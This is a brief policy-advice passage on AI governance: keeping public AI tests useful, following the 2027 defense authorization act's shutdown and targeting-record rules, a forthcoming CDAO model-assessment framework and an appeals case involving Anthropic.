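A year without outside users is a warning sign for a public test. If every new model passes the test, its developers need to make it harder or retire it.

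People working on legislation should first read the final text of the 2027 defense authorization act. If Congress keeps the rules on shutdown and targeting records, they should then find out whether the Pentagon obeys them. If Congress drops those rules, the next good opportunity to pass them is the 2028 bill.

Two government decisions could change where all advocates should put their effort. The CDAO-led framework for assessing AI models is due in June 2027. If it measures "objectivity" but leaves out control, outside methods for testing control will become more valuable. If the full appeals court rules for Anthropic, companies will have more room to negotiate limits in their contracts. If it rules against Anthropic or declines to hear the case, advocates who want such limits would do better to seek them from Congress.
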